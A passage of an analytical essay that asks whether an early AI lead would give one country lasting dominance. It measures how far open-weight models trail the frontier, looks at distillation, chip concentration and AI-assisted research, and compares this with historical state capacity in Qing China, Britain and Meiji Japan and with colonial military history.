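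The finding also suggests that a leader would fail to dominate countries that can use what they copy, because fast copying protects them. Germany and the United States could do this when they industrialized, and China is the obvious candidate today. Fast copying between American and Chinese companies makes much less difference to a country with unreliable electricity and few engineers, though it does offer that country a choice of suppliers.

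### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are a convenient measure of copying because anyone can test them and most of their developers are not among the leaders. In December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

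| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Weights published | Days behind at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

The United States leads the world in closed models, but the best open-weight model, which people can run themselves, is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 3 December it scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which put it about three months behind Kimi.

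Followers are closest to the frontier when they publish a model, so the lag at that moment understates how far behind they usually are. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Twenty-nine days later the lag had grown to 93 days, since no open-weight model had improved on it. An average over time is a fairer measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the gap has averaged 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

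Other tests show longer lags. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, compares models on hacking and other security tasks. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* reports, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how it will perform on unfamiliar work.

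The measured lag can also depend on the test used. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B matched the frontier as it stood 71 days earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis judged that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. Any single figure for the lag is therefore not very reliable, but the estimates, which range from about two to ten months, are all very short compared with the time Germany took to catch up with Britain.

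The lag shrank at first, but the measures show no clear trend since early 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about sixteen months after OpenAI offered that model to developers. The lag for GPT-4o was seven months. In the benchmark study, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI once put the average gap at three months and 7 points, slightly less than its figures for 2026. Raschka's figures for Chinese models, however, fell from 130 days to 95 and then 64.

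Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture for the followers. It uses data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. Open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, so closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. But task length has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, small changes in either rate would move that date a long way, and Mozilla campaigns for open-source software.

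Followers could still lose ground. Developers with many paying customers can train their models on how those customers respond. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate. It predicts that the long-run outcome will depend more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to pay for the next model. A company that gives its weights away has to find that revenue elsewhere.

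### Copying from a rival's answers, and falling prices

Followers stay close partly because they can use existing models to build their own. In a technique called distillation, developers send a model many questions and train another model on its answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to turn a small Meta model into a passable assistant, called Alpaca, for less than $600. The method works even if the original model's developer reveals nothing about how it was built.

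Distillation has limits. Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs picked up its style much better than its knowledge, and closed little of the gap on tasks that the examples didn't cover. A follower therefore needs a strong model of its own already, and a great many examples. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, part of the Chinese companies' speed depends on access that American developers are trying to cut off. The developers could cut it off completely only by keeping their best models away from customers, and they would then lose the sales that fund their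 research.

Prices for a given level of ability have also dropped quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed model by three points on another index from Artificial Analysis and cost 60 percent as much. An early lead in AI therefore loses its commercial value unusually fast. A company that charged a high price for translation in 2023 would now compete with models that translate for almost nothing.

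Cheaper AI helps a country do what the leader did a year or two ago, but it doesn't necessarily bring that country closer to the leader's total output. If better software lets every chip do ten times as much work, a country with a hundred thousand chips gains ten times as much output as one with ten thousand, and the ratio of their outputs stays the same.

### Where the chips are

Compute is much more concentrated than knowledge of how to build models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China had 15 percent. The dataset included only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total AI supercomputer performance, and Chinese owners may have disclosed less than American ones. Oxford University researchers counted only 32 countries with data centres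 specialised for AI, according to *The Global A.I. Divide* (New York Times, 2025). American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

These figures can support either side. If the United States has about five times China's compute, that advantage has given it a lead of only a few months in model quality. A follower needs less compute to reach the same point because it can skip experiments that the leader has already shown to be fruitless. On this evidence, American control of chips has not stopped China from building models close to the frontier.

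But a country's economic gain from AI depends on how much AI it can run as well as on how good its best model is. If two countries have equally good models but one has five times as many chips, that country can run five times as many AI engineers, analysts or researchers at once. Building a matching data centre takes far longer than the few minutes needed to copy a model, because the other country has to buy chips and build power supplies. In Sytsma's simulations, the leader spends extra income on hardware and gains from running more AI, which shows how a gap could widen even where software spreads freely.

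AI models have spread much more widely than the machines needed to run them on a large scale. Even an open-weight model isn't free to use. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and at one byte each, it takes nine 80-gigabyte AI chips just to hold them in memory. A university can afford that, but serving a whole country takes far more chips, so most countries have to rent them abroad.

### Whether AI now speeds up its own development

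A follower can keep up with a leader that advances at a steady rate, but would find it harder if the leader's AI were speeding up the leader's research. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of DeepMind's production code, but an internal index of its models' abilities kept rising at the same pace. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

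Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts may be compatible. If AI research is getting harder, help from AI could be a major reason progress has held steady instead of slowing. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of work too recent for the October report, or he may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than his staff were in a technical assessment. To settle the matter, DeepMind would have to estimate how fast it would have advanced without AI, which can't be determined from a steady index.

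The October figures show why writing code faster might not speed up research much. If AI handled 12 percent of code changes alone, and all changes took equal effort, engineers would save 12 percent of their work on code, plus whatever AI saved them on the rest. They would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and decide what the results meant. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and that achieving it would not remove the obstacles to putting AI to use. They acknowledged in AI as Normal Technology that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

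A lag of a few months is reassuring to a country trying to catch up only while progress is steady. If a follower stays four months behind a leader whose research becomes three times as fast, those four months will contain what used to be a year of progress. The same effect makes the larger economy pull away in Davidson's hyperbola, and here too the gap would close again if progress later levelled off.

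Developers could also choose not to release the AI that speeds up research. Raschka warns that developers may have reached their published scores earlier with private models, so the true lag may already be longer than he measured. If a company never released its best model, rivals couldn't use it in their own research or learn from its answers. Competition for customers now gives developers a strong reason to release their models, but a company might delay release if it expected its private model to put it far ahead within a year.

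Even then, slow adoption would limit what the leader could do with its ordinary economy in the time available, but it offers less protection against hostile uses. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, believe that rival states can match frontier abilities within months, but they acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A government with a few months' lead in finding software flaws could exploit them against another country without first reorganising its hospitals or retraining its workforce.

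## Whether state capacity decides who keeps up

In the late nineteenth century almost any government could buy steam engines, rifles and railway track from Europe, but few could use them across a whole country. Many economic historians think this was partly due to differences in state capacity, meaning a government's ability to raise revenue, enforce rules and carry out policy across its territory. A government with little state capacity can't pay for schools, railways or a modern army, however freely the technology spreads. If the same is true of AI, then tax offices, courts and public records may matter as much as chips for which countries keep up.

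### What Britain and China could collect

The Qing emperors, who ruled China from 1644 to 1911, faced almost no legal limits on their power but collected very little tax. *The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin, 2017) compares their revenue with that of several European states.

| Central government revenue per person per year | 1700–49 | 1750–99 | 1800–49 | 1850–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, in grams of silver | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
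| England, in grams of silver | 93.5 | 158.4 | 303.8 | 344.1 |
| China, in days of an unskilled worker's wages | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| England, in days of an unskilled worker's wages | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 19.4 |

Comparing government revenue in silver exaggerates the gap between England and Qing China, because English wages were higher. Measured in days of work, the English government collected about four times as much per person as the Qing in the early eighteenth century and fourteen times as much a hundred years later. By the late eighteenth century, it collected more silver from fewer than nine million people than the Qing did from almost 300 million.

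British taxes rose from 3 percent of national income in 1688 to 18 percent in 1810, when the country was at war with Napoleon. Customs and excise duties supplied nearly 70 percent of revenue by the end of the eighteenth century. Excise is a tax on goods made at home, such as beer, so collecting it took a large staff of officials to inspect breweries and measure their output. The money paid for the navy and let Britain borrow far more than it collected in any one year, because lenders trusted that future taxes would cover the interest.

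The Qing had much less to spend and couldn't borrow on this scale. *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng 2011) reconstructs the budget for 1766. Of that budget, 61 percent went to soldiers, 23 percent to civilian administration and 9 percent to flood control on the Yellow River, which left less than 7 percent for everything else. The government saved silver instead of issuing debt. Its reserve peaked at about 70 million taels in the 1790s, or roughly two years of taxes. Putting down the White Lotus rebellion of 1796 to 1804 then cost nearly 150 million. To raise money in emergencies, officials sold government posts, collected land taxes in advance and forced wealthy families to contribute.

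### Why a vast empire taxed lightly

Sng's explanation is that the emperor could not monitor his officials. In 1853, news that rebels had taken the city of Wuchang, about 1,000 kilometres from Beijing, took eight days to reach the court. Local officials took advantage of this weak oversight to demand extra payments from peasants and keep the money. Peasants would revolt if they lost too much, so the emperor had to keep his own taxes low enough to leave room for what his officials stole.

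Suppose peasants will revolt if they lose more than 30 percent of their harvest. If officials take 10 percent, the emperor can safely ask for 20, but if they take 25, he can ask for only 5. In Sng's model, economic growth makes this worse because officials have more to gain from stealing, so they take a larger share. Past a certain point, the emperor's revenue falls as the economy grows. By Sng's estimate, Qing revenue would have fed and clothed 9.6 percent of the population in 1685 but only 2.3 percent in 1848. The burden on peasants was still substantial. Sng cites an estimate that corruption consumed 22 percent of farm output in 1873.

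If Sng is right, taxes should have been lower and officials sparser further from Beijing. Records from around 1820 fit this prediction. Distant regions paid less land tax per person and had fewer counties for a given area, even after Sng allowed for population density. The number of counties had no clear relationship with distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, two earlier capitals, so the Qing probably didn't just inherit the pattern.

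Ma and Rubin put more weight on the emperor's absolute power. In a crisis he could seize any wealth he could find, so he could not credibly promise officials that they would keep a good salary. He paid them little, asked them for little and let them collect unrecorded income, which was safer from seizure because he couldn't see it. From 1724 the Yongzheng emperor tried to reform this system by legalising some local surcharges and recording them as funds for local government. Higher officials began diverting the money once it was on the books, and the government had largely abandoned the policy by the end of the century.

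The two explanations overlap, but they differ on what would have helped. Faster news and better accounts would have solved much of the problem that Sng describes. In Ma and Rubin's explanation, these improvements would have made officials' income easier to confiscate, and the emperor would also have needed legal limits on his own power.

### How European rulers came to collect more

Most European kings had the opposite problem, because they shared control over taxes with provinces, towns and nobles. *Fiscal Centralization, Limited Government, and Public Revenues in Europe, 1650–1913* (Dincecco 2009) describes two obstacles to higher revenue. Each region had its own tax privileges and tried to make the others pay for the kingdom. Kings also controlled spending and often used the money for wars, so the assemblies that approved taxes had good reason to refuse. A king short of money might then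 seize property or force people to lend to him, which made the assemblies trust him even less.

Governments removed the first obstacle by imposing uniform national taxes. England had taxed uniformly since the Middle Ages, France began in 1790, and several of its neighbours followed after French armies conquered or defeated them. Spain waited until 1844. The second obstacle usually lasted decades longer, until parliaments won control of the budget. In the Netherlands, centralisation roughly doubled the tax base, but King Willem I ran up debts of more than 200 percent of GDP and hid the state of the finances. Parliament rejected his budget after the truth came out in 1839, and he abdicated. From 1848, Dutch governments had to submit a budget to parliament every year.

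War gave rulers a reason to accept limits on their spending. After 1800 a defeated ruler was more likely to lose his throne, so a larger army became worth more to him than freedom to spend as he liked. Dincecco found that, across eleven countries, governments with both uniform taxes and parliamentary control of spending collected significantly more revenue per person.

War was not essential, though. *Asia's little divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi 2014) compares China with Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed in almost unbroken peace for more than two centuries. Around 1840 the Qing government collected at most 2 percent of national income, while the shogun collected over 15 percent of the income of his own lands. With a different set of income estimates, the shogun's share was closer to four times the Qing share. His lands were about a ninetieth the size of China's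 main provinces, and he had only 40 to 50 local magistrates to supervise, compared with about 1,500 in China.

### Japan and China under the same pressure

Western powers used warships to force both countries to open their ports, then limited their tariffs by treaty. Japan already had high taxes, but they went to the shogun and some 260 local lords, each with his own officials and soldiers. In 1868 rebels overthrew the shogun and formed a government in the name of the Meiji emperor. Three years later the new government abolished the lords' domains, replaced them with prefectures under governors it appointed, and gave the lords pensions.

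Japan's government then changed how people paid their taxes. Peasants had handed over part of each harvest, so revenue had varied with the weather and the price of rice. From 1873 officials surveyed the land, gave each owner a title deed and charged 3 percent of the land's assessed value in cash every year. After peasants protested, the government cut the rate to 2.5 percent in 1877. The land tax supplied most of the government's tax revenue in that decade and gave it a fairly predictable income to plan with.

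Conscription, which also began in 1873, ended the samurai's monopoly on military service and gave the central government an army independent of the old lords. In 1877 that army defeated a large samurai rebellion. A law of 1872 required elementary schooling for girls as well as boys. Fewer than a third of children attended at first, partly because local people had to pay most of the cost. Some parents rioted, but by 1905 more than nine in ten children were enrolled. The schools taught future soldiers and factory workers to read instructions, and taught a common language in a country with strong regional dialects.

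China's effort, the Self-Strengthening Movement, lasted from about 1861 to 1895. Provincial leaders such as Li Hongzhang founded modern arsenals, shipyards and a steamship company, and hired foreign engineers to run some of them. The projects were often impressive, but each depended on the revenue its patron could keep for it. Much of that revenue came from customs duties and the likin, a tax on goods in transit that provinces had introduced in the 1850s to pay for fighting rebels. China had no national budget to combine these funds, and regional commanders ran separate fleets that did not reliably help one another. By 1895 Japan had more than 3,000 kilometres of railway, while China, a far larger country, had a few hundred.

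The Qing also left the old administration mostly in place. They never surveyed the whole country's land in more than 260 years of rule, so they had no equivalent of the Japanese title deeds to base a new tax on. Until 1905 the civil service examinations tested candidates on the Confucian classics, which gave ambitious students little reason to study engineering. Total revenue roughly doubled in silver after 1850 but hardly rose in real terms.

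Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2016), in *Geopolitics and Asia’s Little Divergence*, argue that size explains the different responses. Pressure from the West gave a small country a clear reason to centralise, but it put conflicting demands on a large one. The Qing had to defend both a long coast and inland frontiers thousands of kilometres away, and in the 1870s officials argued over which should get the money. Giving provincial leaders their own armies and revenue allowed a quick response but weakened Beijing.

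Besides being larger than Japan, China had just been through the Taiping rebellion, which killed tens of millions of people, while Japan had suffered nothing comparable. Pseudoerasmus (2014) points out in *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence* that Ottoman, Egyptian and Iranian rulers also tried to modernise, but only Japan transformed its institutions and sustained economic growth. With one success among several attempts, historians can't tell how much of Japan's success came from its tax system and how much from other advantages, such as high literacy before 1868.

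### Whether capacity came before industry

Rich countries can afford large governments, so high taxes might result from industrialization rather than cause it. The blog post *The Underbelly of State Capacity* makes this objection and extends it to state capacity in general.

The timing in Britain and Japan is evidence against the simplest version of the objection. British taxes had reached 18 percent of national income by 1810, before factories accounted for much of the country's output, and Japan had the shogun's tax system before it had any factories. Dincecco and Katz (2013), in *State Capacity and Long-Run Economic Performance*, studied eleven European countries over four centuries and found a significant direct link between centralised tax systems and economic growth. They concluded that governments' greater ability to raise revenue was part of the reason.

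State capacity was not enough for a country to industrialize early. In Ma and Rubin's figures, the Dutch Republic collected more tax per person than England throughout the eighteenth century, yet the Netherlands industrialized decades after Britain and Belgium.

The timing of revenue growth seems to contradict the whole account, because Western countries became rich at least half a century before their governments became large. Lee and Paine (2023) report in *The Great Revenue Divergence* that in 1913 Western central governments collected on average only 2.5 times as much revenue per person as non-Western ones, and that Chile and Uruguay collected more per person than any country in Western Europe. Between 1914 and 1969, revenue per person rose fifteenfold in the average Western country, sixteenfold in Japan and about fourfold elsewhere.

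These findings are compatible with the earlier gap between England and China because Lee and Paine average dozens of countries, while England and China were near opposite extremes. Britain was also collecting a much smaller share of its income in 1913 than it had while fighting Napoleon. Lee and Paine argue that Western states had built capable bureaucracies by then but used them fully only when the world wars and the welfare state required it. Chile could match these states' revenue with a much simpler administration by taxing trade at its ports. After 1914, governments everywhere needed more money, but those that had relied on trade taxes couldn't quickly learn to assess millions of incomes.

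Revenue is an imperfect measure of state capacity because it also depends on how much money a government needs and how easily it can collect it. Probably some capacity came before industry and helped countries adopt it, and industrial wealth then paid for much more capacity. Countries that began without state capacity or industrial wealth had trouble acquiring either.

### AI as a critical juncture

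The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the term "critical juncture" for a shock that turns a small difference between institutions into a large one. Their standard example is the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. Labour became scarce, so workers across Europe could ask for better terms. Lords in Eastern Europe were powerful enough to hold wages down and tighten serfdom. Feudalism weakened in Western Europe, where lords lacked that power.

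In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) argue that AI will be another critical juncture, for four reasons. One is that AI affects many industries in different ways, so each country will adapt its institutions to the industries it depends on. Another is that AI changes faster than laws do, so rules written before AI will often determine how a country responds. In one study they cite, American social media platforms removed deepfakes that users reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations, because only copyright had a specific law behind it. China had passed rules on deepfakes in 2022 but often applied them poorly.

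Nagar and Eaves's other reasons are unequal access and disagreement among officials. Most AI computing power is in the United States and China, while 2.2 billion people are still offline. Governments agreed in 2020 that COVID-19 was an infectious disease, but they disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates treats it as a way to industrialize and has spent heavily on chips. Britain worried about catastrophic harm and created an institute to test models. Other governments mainly expect job losses. Nagar and Eaves conclude that the faster AI improves and the more a few countries control it, the more institutions will diverge.

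The argument is stronger on why institutions will differ than on why some countries will end up weaker. Britain and the Emirates can have quite different institutions without either gaining power over the other. A lasting divergence is more likely to come from unequal access to AI, or from governments that are too slow to change laws that keep hospitals or banks from using it.

Japan and China also only partly fit the idea of a critical juncture. The arrival of Western warships magnified a difference in their institutions, but that difference was already large and had been growing for more than a century. If AI works in the same way, a country's current ability to tax and administer should be a fair guide to how it will cope, and small accidents will matter less than the example of the Black Death suggests.

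### Whether AI could supply what weak governments lack

AI can do office work that governments previously had to hire people to do. To double its number of tax inspectors, the Qing state would have had to find, train, pay and supervise thousands of educated men. A poor country today could use AI to check tax returns, answer citizens' questions in local languages or summarise medical records, at a small cost per case. India already runs Bhashini, a public translation service for Indian languages.

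Togo had measurable success with a simpler kind of AI. In 2020 its government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people but had no register of them. Researchers used phone records and satellite images to train a system that estimated which people were poorest, and the government paid them through their phones. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the system wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer of the poor than the government's other options, which targeted whole areas. A full register of households would have done better still. The system was a cheap but partial substitute for state capacity, and it depended on a working phone network, mobile payments and help from foreign researchers.

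In health care, the World Bank's example of Bangladeshi clinics using AI to screen for eye damage supports the same conclusion. In both countries, AI did one well-defined job inside an organisation that could act on the result. Collecting taxes or running a ministry involves many such jobs, and some of the people involved would prefer that the work fail.

The first reason to think AI will mainly help governments that are already capable is that they have more data. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 27 percent of people in low-income countries and 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 percent worldwide. People who are offline leave few digital records for a government to analyse. Suppose two tax offices buy the same software, but one has records on 90 percent of businesses and the other on 20 percent. If the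 software catches half of the tax evaders on file, and evasion is equally common among businesses with and without records, the first office will catch 45 percent of all evaders and the second 10 percent. In practice the gap would be wider, since businesses that never register are probably the most likely to evade tax.

Someone must also act on what the software finds. An inspector has to visit the business, and a court has to enforce the bill. According to Okolo and Raji, 13 African countries had published AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, but writing a strategy takes far less capacity than carrying it out. Critics of a proposed AI law in Kenya complained that it had no effective means of enforcement.

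The two explanations of Qing weakness lead to different predictions about how AI would affect weak states. On Sng's account, AI should help them a great deal, because it makes distant officials much easier to monitor. A ministry could compare every district's receipts with its harvests, electricity use and trade, and investigate any mismatches. On Ma and Rubin's account, such monitoring would work only where the law protects people from the government. Elsewhere, officials and business owners would expect the state to seize any wealth it could detect, so they would keep their dealings in cash or sabotage the new system, much as Qing officials resisted having their surcharges officially recorded.

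Countries with moderate state capacity may gain the most from AI. India, Indonesia and Brazil have digital records and trained officials, but too few officials for their populations, and AI could relieve that shortage. The poorest states lack more of what AI needs to work, and the richest already have many of the skills it would supply. If so, AI would narrow the power gap between the leading countries and some large developing ones, but leave the weakest states further behind.

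### Governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes

European parliaments gained power over kings because kings needed money that only taxpayers could provide. If most income came from AI systems instead of people's work, a government could collect what it needed from a few companies and would have less reason to bargain with anyone else. In 2025 the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse in oil-dependent countries. Governments with large oil revenues often tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, and they have less reason to pay for schools because their revenue doesn't depend on an educated workforce.

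Income from AI would probably be as easy to collect as the duties Chile charged at its ports. A government wouldn't need to assess millions of people if it could tax a few dozen data centres. It might then lose the administrative skill and public cooperation it would need if the income stopped, even while its revenue made it look strong.

Few developing countries would face this temptation soon, because most of the profits would go to foreign companies. Their more immediate problem would be lost tax revenue. If a foreign AI service replaces a call centre in Manila, the Philippine government loses the taxes on the workers' wages and may collect little from the AI company.

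The resource curse would be a greater danger in the countries that lead in AI. Leicht expects that American voters will be able to make their government share the gains, but they would have less influence over a government that needed neither their work nor their taxes. AI could also replace many of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Norway, the usual counterexample, has kept competitive elections and high income taxes while growing rich from oil, but it had already been a democracy with an effective tax system for decades when it found the oil, and oil never replaced its workers.

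## Whether an AI lead would become military dominance

European governments turned tax revenue into power over other countries largely by spending it on armies and navies. In the introduction to *Power over Peoples* (2010), Daniel Headrick cites figures showing that Europeans and their overseas descendants controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914. The 1914 figure must include independent countries such as the United States and Brazil, since the Americas make up more than a quarter of the world's land.

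### How industrial technology became conquest

Headrick argues that European expansion had almost stalled by the early nineteenth century. Afghans destroyed a British army as it retreated from Kabul in 1842. France needed decades and a very large army to conquer Algeria, and malaria killed most Europeans who tried to enter the interior of tropical Africa. New technology then removed these obstacles one at a time.

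Steam power let warships attack cities far upstream. Sailing warships dominated the open sea but could rarely do this, because they needed deep water and a favourable wind. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that the East India Company sent to China in 1840, needed only six feet of water when fully loaded. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures, an online history project, it could also tow larger warships within range of coastal forts.

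Quinine, a drug made from the bark of a South American tree, did the same for tropical Africa. A British expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost about a third of its Europeans, mostly to fever. In 1854 another expedition up the river took quinine daily, and all its Europeans survived.

Guns improved most from the 1860s onward. A soldier usually stood to load a musket through the muzzle, and could fire it two or three times a minute. Breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear, let him reload lying down, fire several times as fast and hit targets much further away. The Maxim machine gun of 1884 fired about 600 rounds a minute. The telegraph also let governments move troops from one colony to another before a revolt could spread.

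Headrick considers technology necessary for these conquests but not sufficient. He makes an exception for India, much of which Britain conquered before it had steamers or modern rifles, and gives more weight there to tactics and organisation.

### Why European weapons kept improving

The economic historian Philip Hoffman explains Europe's lead in weapons with a model of repeated contests between rulers, which he sets out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). Two rulers want the same prize, worth P, which might be territory, trade or glory. Each decides whether to fight at all, which requires a fixed cost b for an army and a tax system, and then how many units of military resources, z, to buy. The first ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total resources, so his expected gain is:

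P × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

Here c₁ is what each unit costs him, including the political trouble of raising taxes. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and each unit costs both rulers 1. Each does best by buying 25 units. Each then has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 15, so they fight. If each unit costs the second ruler 3 instead, he does best by buying about 6 units against his rival's 19. He would win only one time in four and expect to lose almost 4, so he stays out and there is no war.

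In Hoffman's model, rulers learn by fighting. The more they spend on war, the more chances their soldiers and gunmakers have to discover something useful, which both sides can adopt before the next war. Rapid improvement therefore requires frequent wars, heavy spending, reliance on gunpowder weapons rather than older ones, and few obstacles to copying rivals.

Western Europe met all four conditions for centuries. Qing China had no neighbour of similar strength, and many of its enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of limited use. Japan improved its firearms quickly during its sixteenth-century civil wars, but had little reason to continue once the Tokugawa shoguns ended them.

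Hoffman estimates that a French infantryman's effective rate of fire rose by about 1.5 percent a year between 1600 and 1750, much faster than productivity grew in most of the economy. After 1815 the European powers fought each other less, but they kept competing in armaments and could now use engineering and science to improve weapons in peacetime.

The political scientist Jason Sharman disputes the link between these weapons and Europe's earlier expansion. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that European expeditions overseas did not use the methods that had transformed war within Europe. Small European forces succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful Asian and African rulers. Critics think he goes too far, since by the 1790s the East India Company had more revenue than any Indian state and a navy that none could match. But the Company's revenue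 came from Indian taxpayers, and Indian bankers lent it money. Sharman's argument covers the period before industrialization, so it is compatible with Headrick's account of what happened afterwards.

### The Opium War and Omdurman

The British fleet that reached China in June 1840 had 48 ships, including four armed steamers and 16 warships with 540 guns. It carried about 4,000 fighting men. Reinforcements later brought the force to around 12,000, many of them Indian, while China had more than 200,000 soldiers spread over several provinces. In January 1841 the British took two forts on the approach to Canton in an hour, killing an estimated 500 or more Chinese while 38 of their own men were wounded.

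An 1847 report to the British government listed British combat losses for the whole war as 69 killed and 451 wounded, and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000. Other estimates of Chinese casualties are below 8,000. Disease killed more of the British force than combat did, with 448 deaths in the second half of 1840 alone.

Britain won the First Opium War partly because it had better weapons and partly because the Chinese court was misinformed. After a defeat in November 1839, Lin Zexu, the imperial commissioner at Canton, sent a report that left the emperor believing China had won a great victory. The court recognised the threat only when the British fleet approached Beijing in August 1840. Sng's account of emperors who could not monitor distant officials applies to war as well as to taxes.

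Britain also won without occupying China. In 1842 its ships sailed up the Yangzi and blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and the court agreed to British terms within weeks.

By 1898 the difference in weapons was much greater. At Omdurman in Sudan, the British general Herbert Kitchener led 25,800 men against 35,000 to 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had driven out Egyptian and British forces in the 1880s. Kitchener's artillery opened fire from nearly three kilometres away, and in the first attack no Mahdist got within 50 metres of his trenches. About 12,000 Mahdists died, compared with 48 of Kitchener's men. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* gives a lower figure, about 10,000 Sudanese casualties.

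More than two-thirds of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese, and a largely Sudanese brigade did some of the hardest fighting. Modern guns had not been enough in 1883, when the Mahdists wiped out an Egyptian army under a British commander. By 1898 Kitchener also had gunboats on the Nile and a new railway across the desert to supply his men, and the Mahdists were willing to charge across open ground.

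### Adwa and Tsushima

Two years before Omdurman, Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion with weapons similar to the Europeans'. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy, which hoped to make his country a protectorate. In March 1896 he brought about 100,000 men to Adwa, most of them with firearms, against an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. The Ethiopians killed about 6,000 of the invaders, many of them Eritreans in Italian service, and captured thousands more. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year.

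Japan defeated a great power at sea. Russia sent its Baltic fleet halfway round the world during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to 1905, and the Japanese navy sank or captured most of it at Tsushima in May 1905. About 5,000 Russians and 117 Japanese died. British shipyards had built Japan's battleships, and investors in London and New York had lent much of the money for the war. But Japan had trained the crews and created the tax system and schools that supported them within 37 years of the Meiji government taking power.

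Both countries benefited from rivalry among the industrial powers. France and Russia were willing to arm Ethiopia against Italy, and Britain had allied with Japan partly to contain Russia.

### How long the advantage lasted

Ethiopia's victory came 55 years after the *Nemesis* first went into battle, and by 1900 the European advantage in weapons was shrinking in most places. Aircraft then restored it for a time. Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935, this time with bombers and poison gas, and took the capital within eight months. Headrick finds that after the Second World War even complete control of the air was not enough to defeat insurgents in mountains, forests and cities.

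Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured this change across nearly 200 wars between unequal opponents. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, and included only wars in which the stronger side's product was at least ten times the weaker side's.

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the stronger side (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2 |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5 |
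| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1 |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8 |

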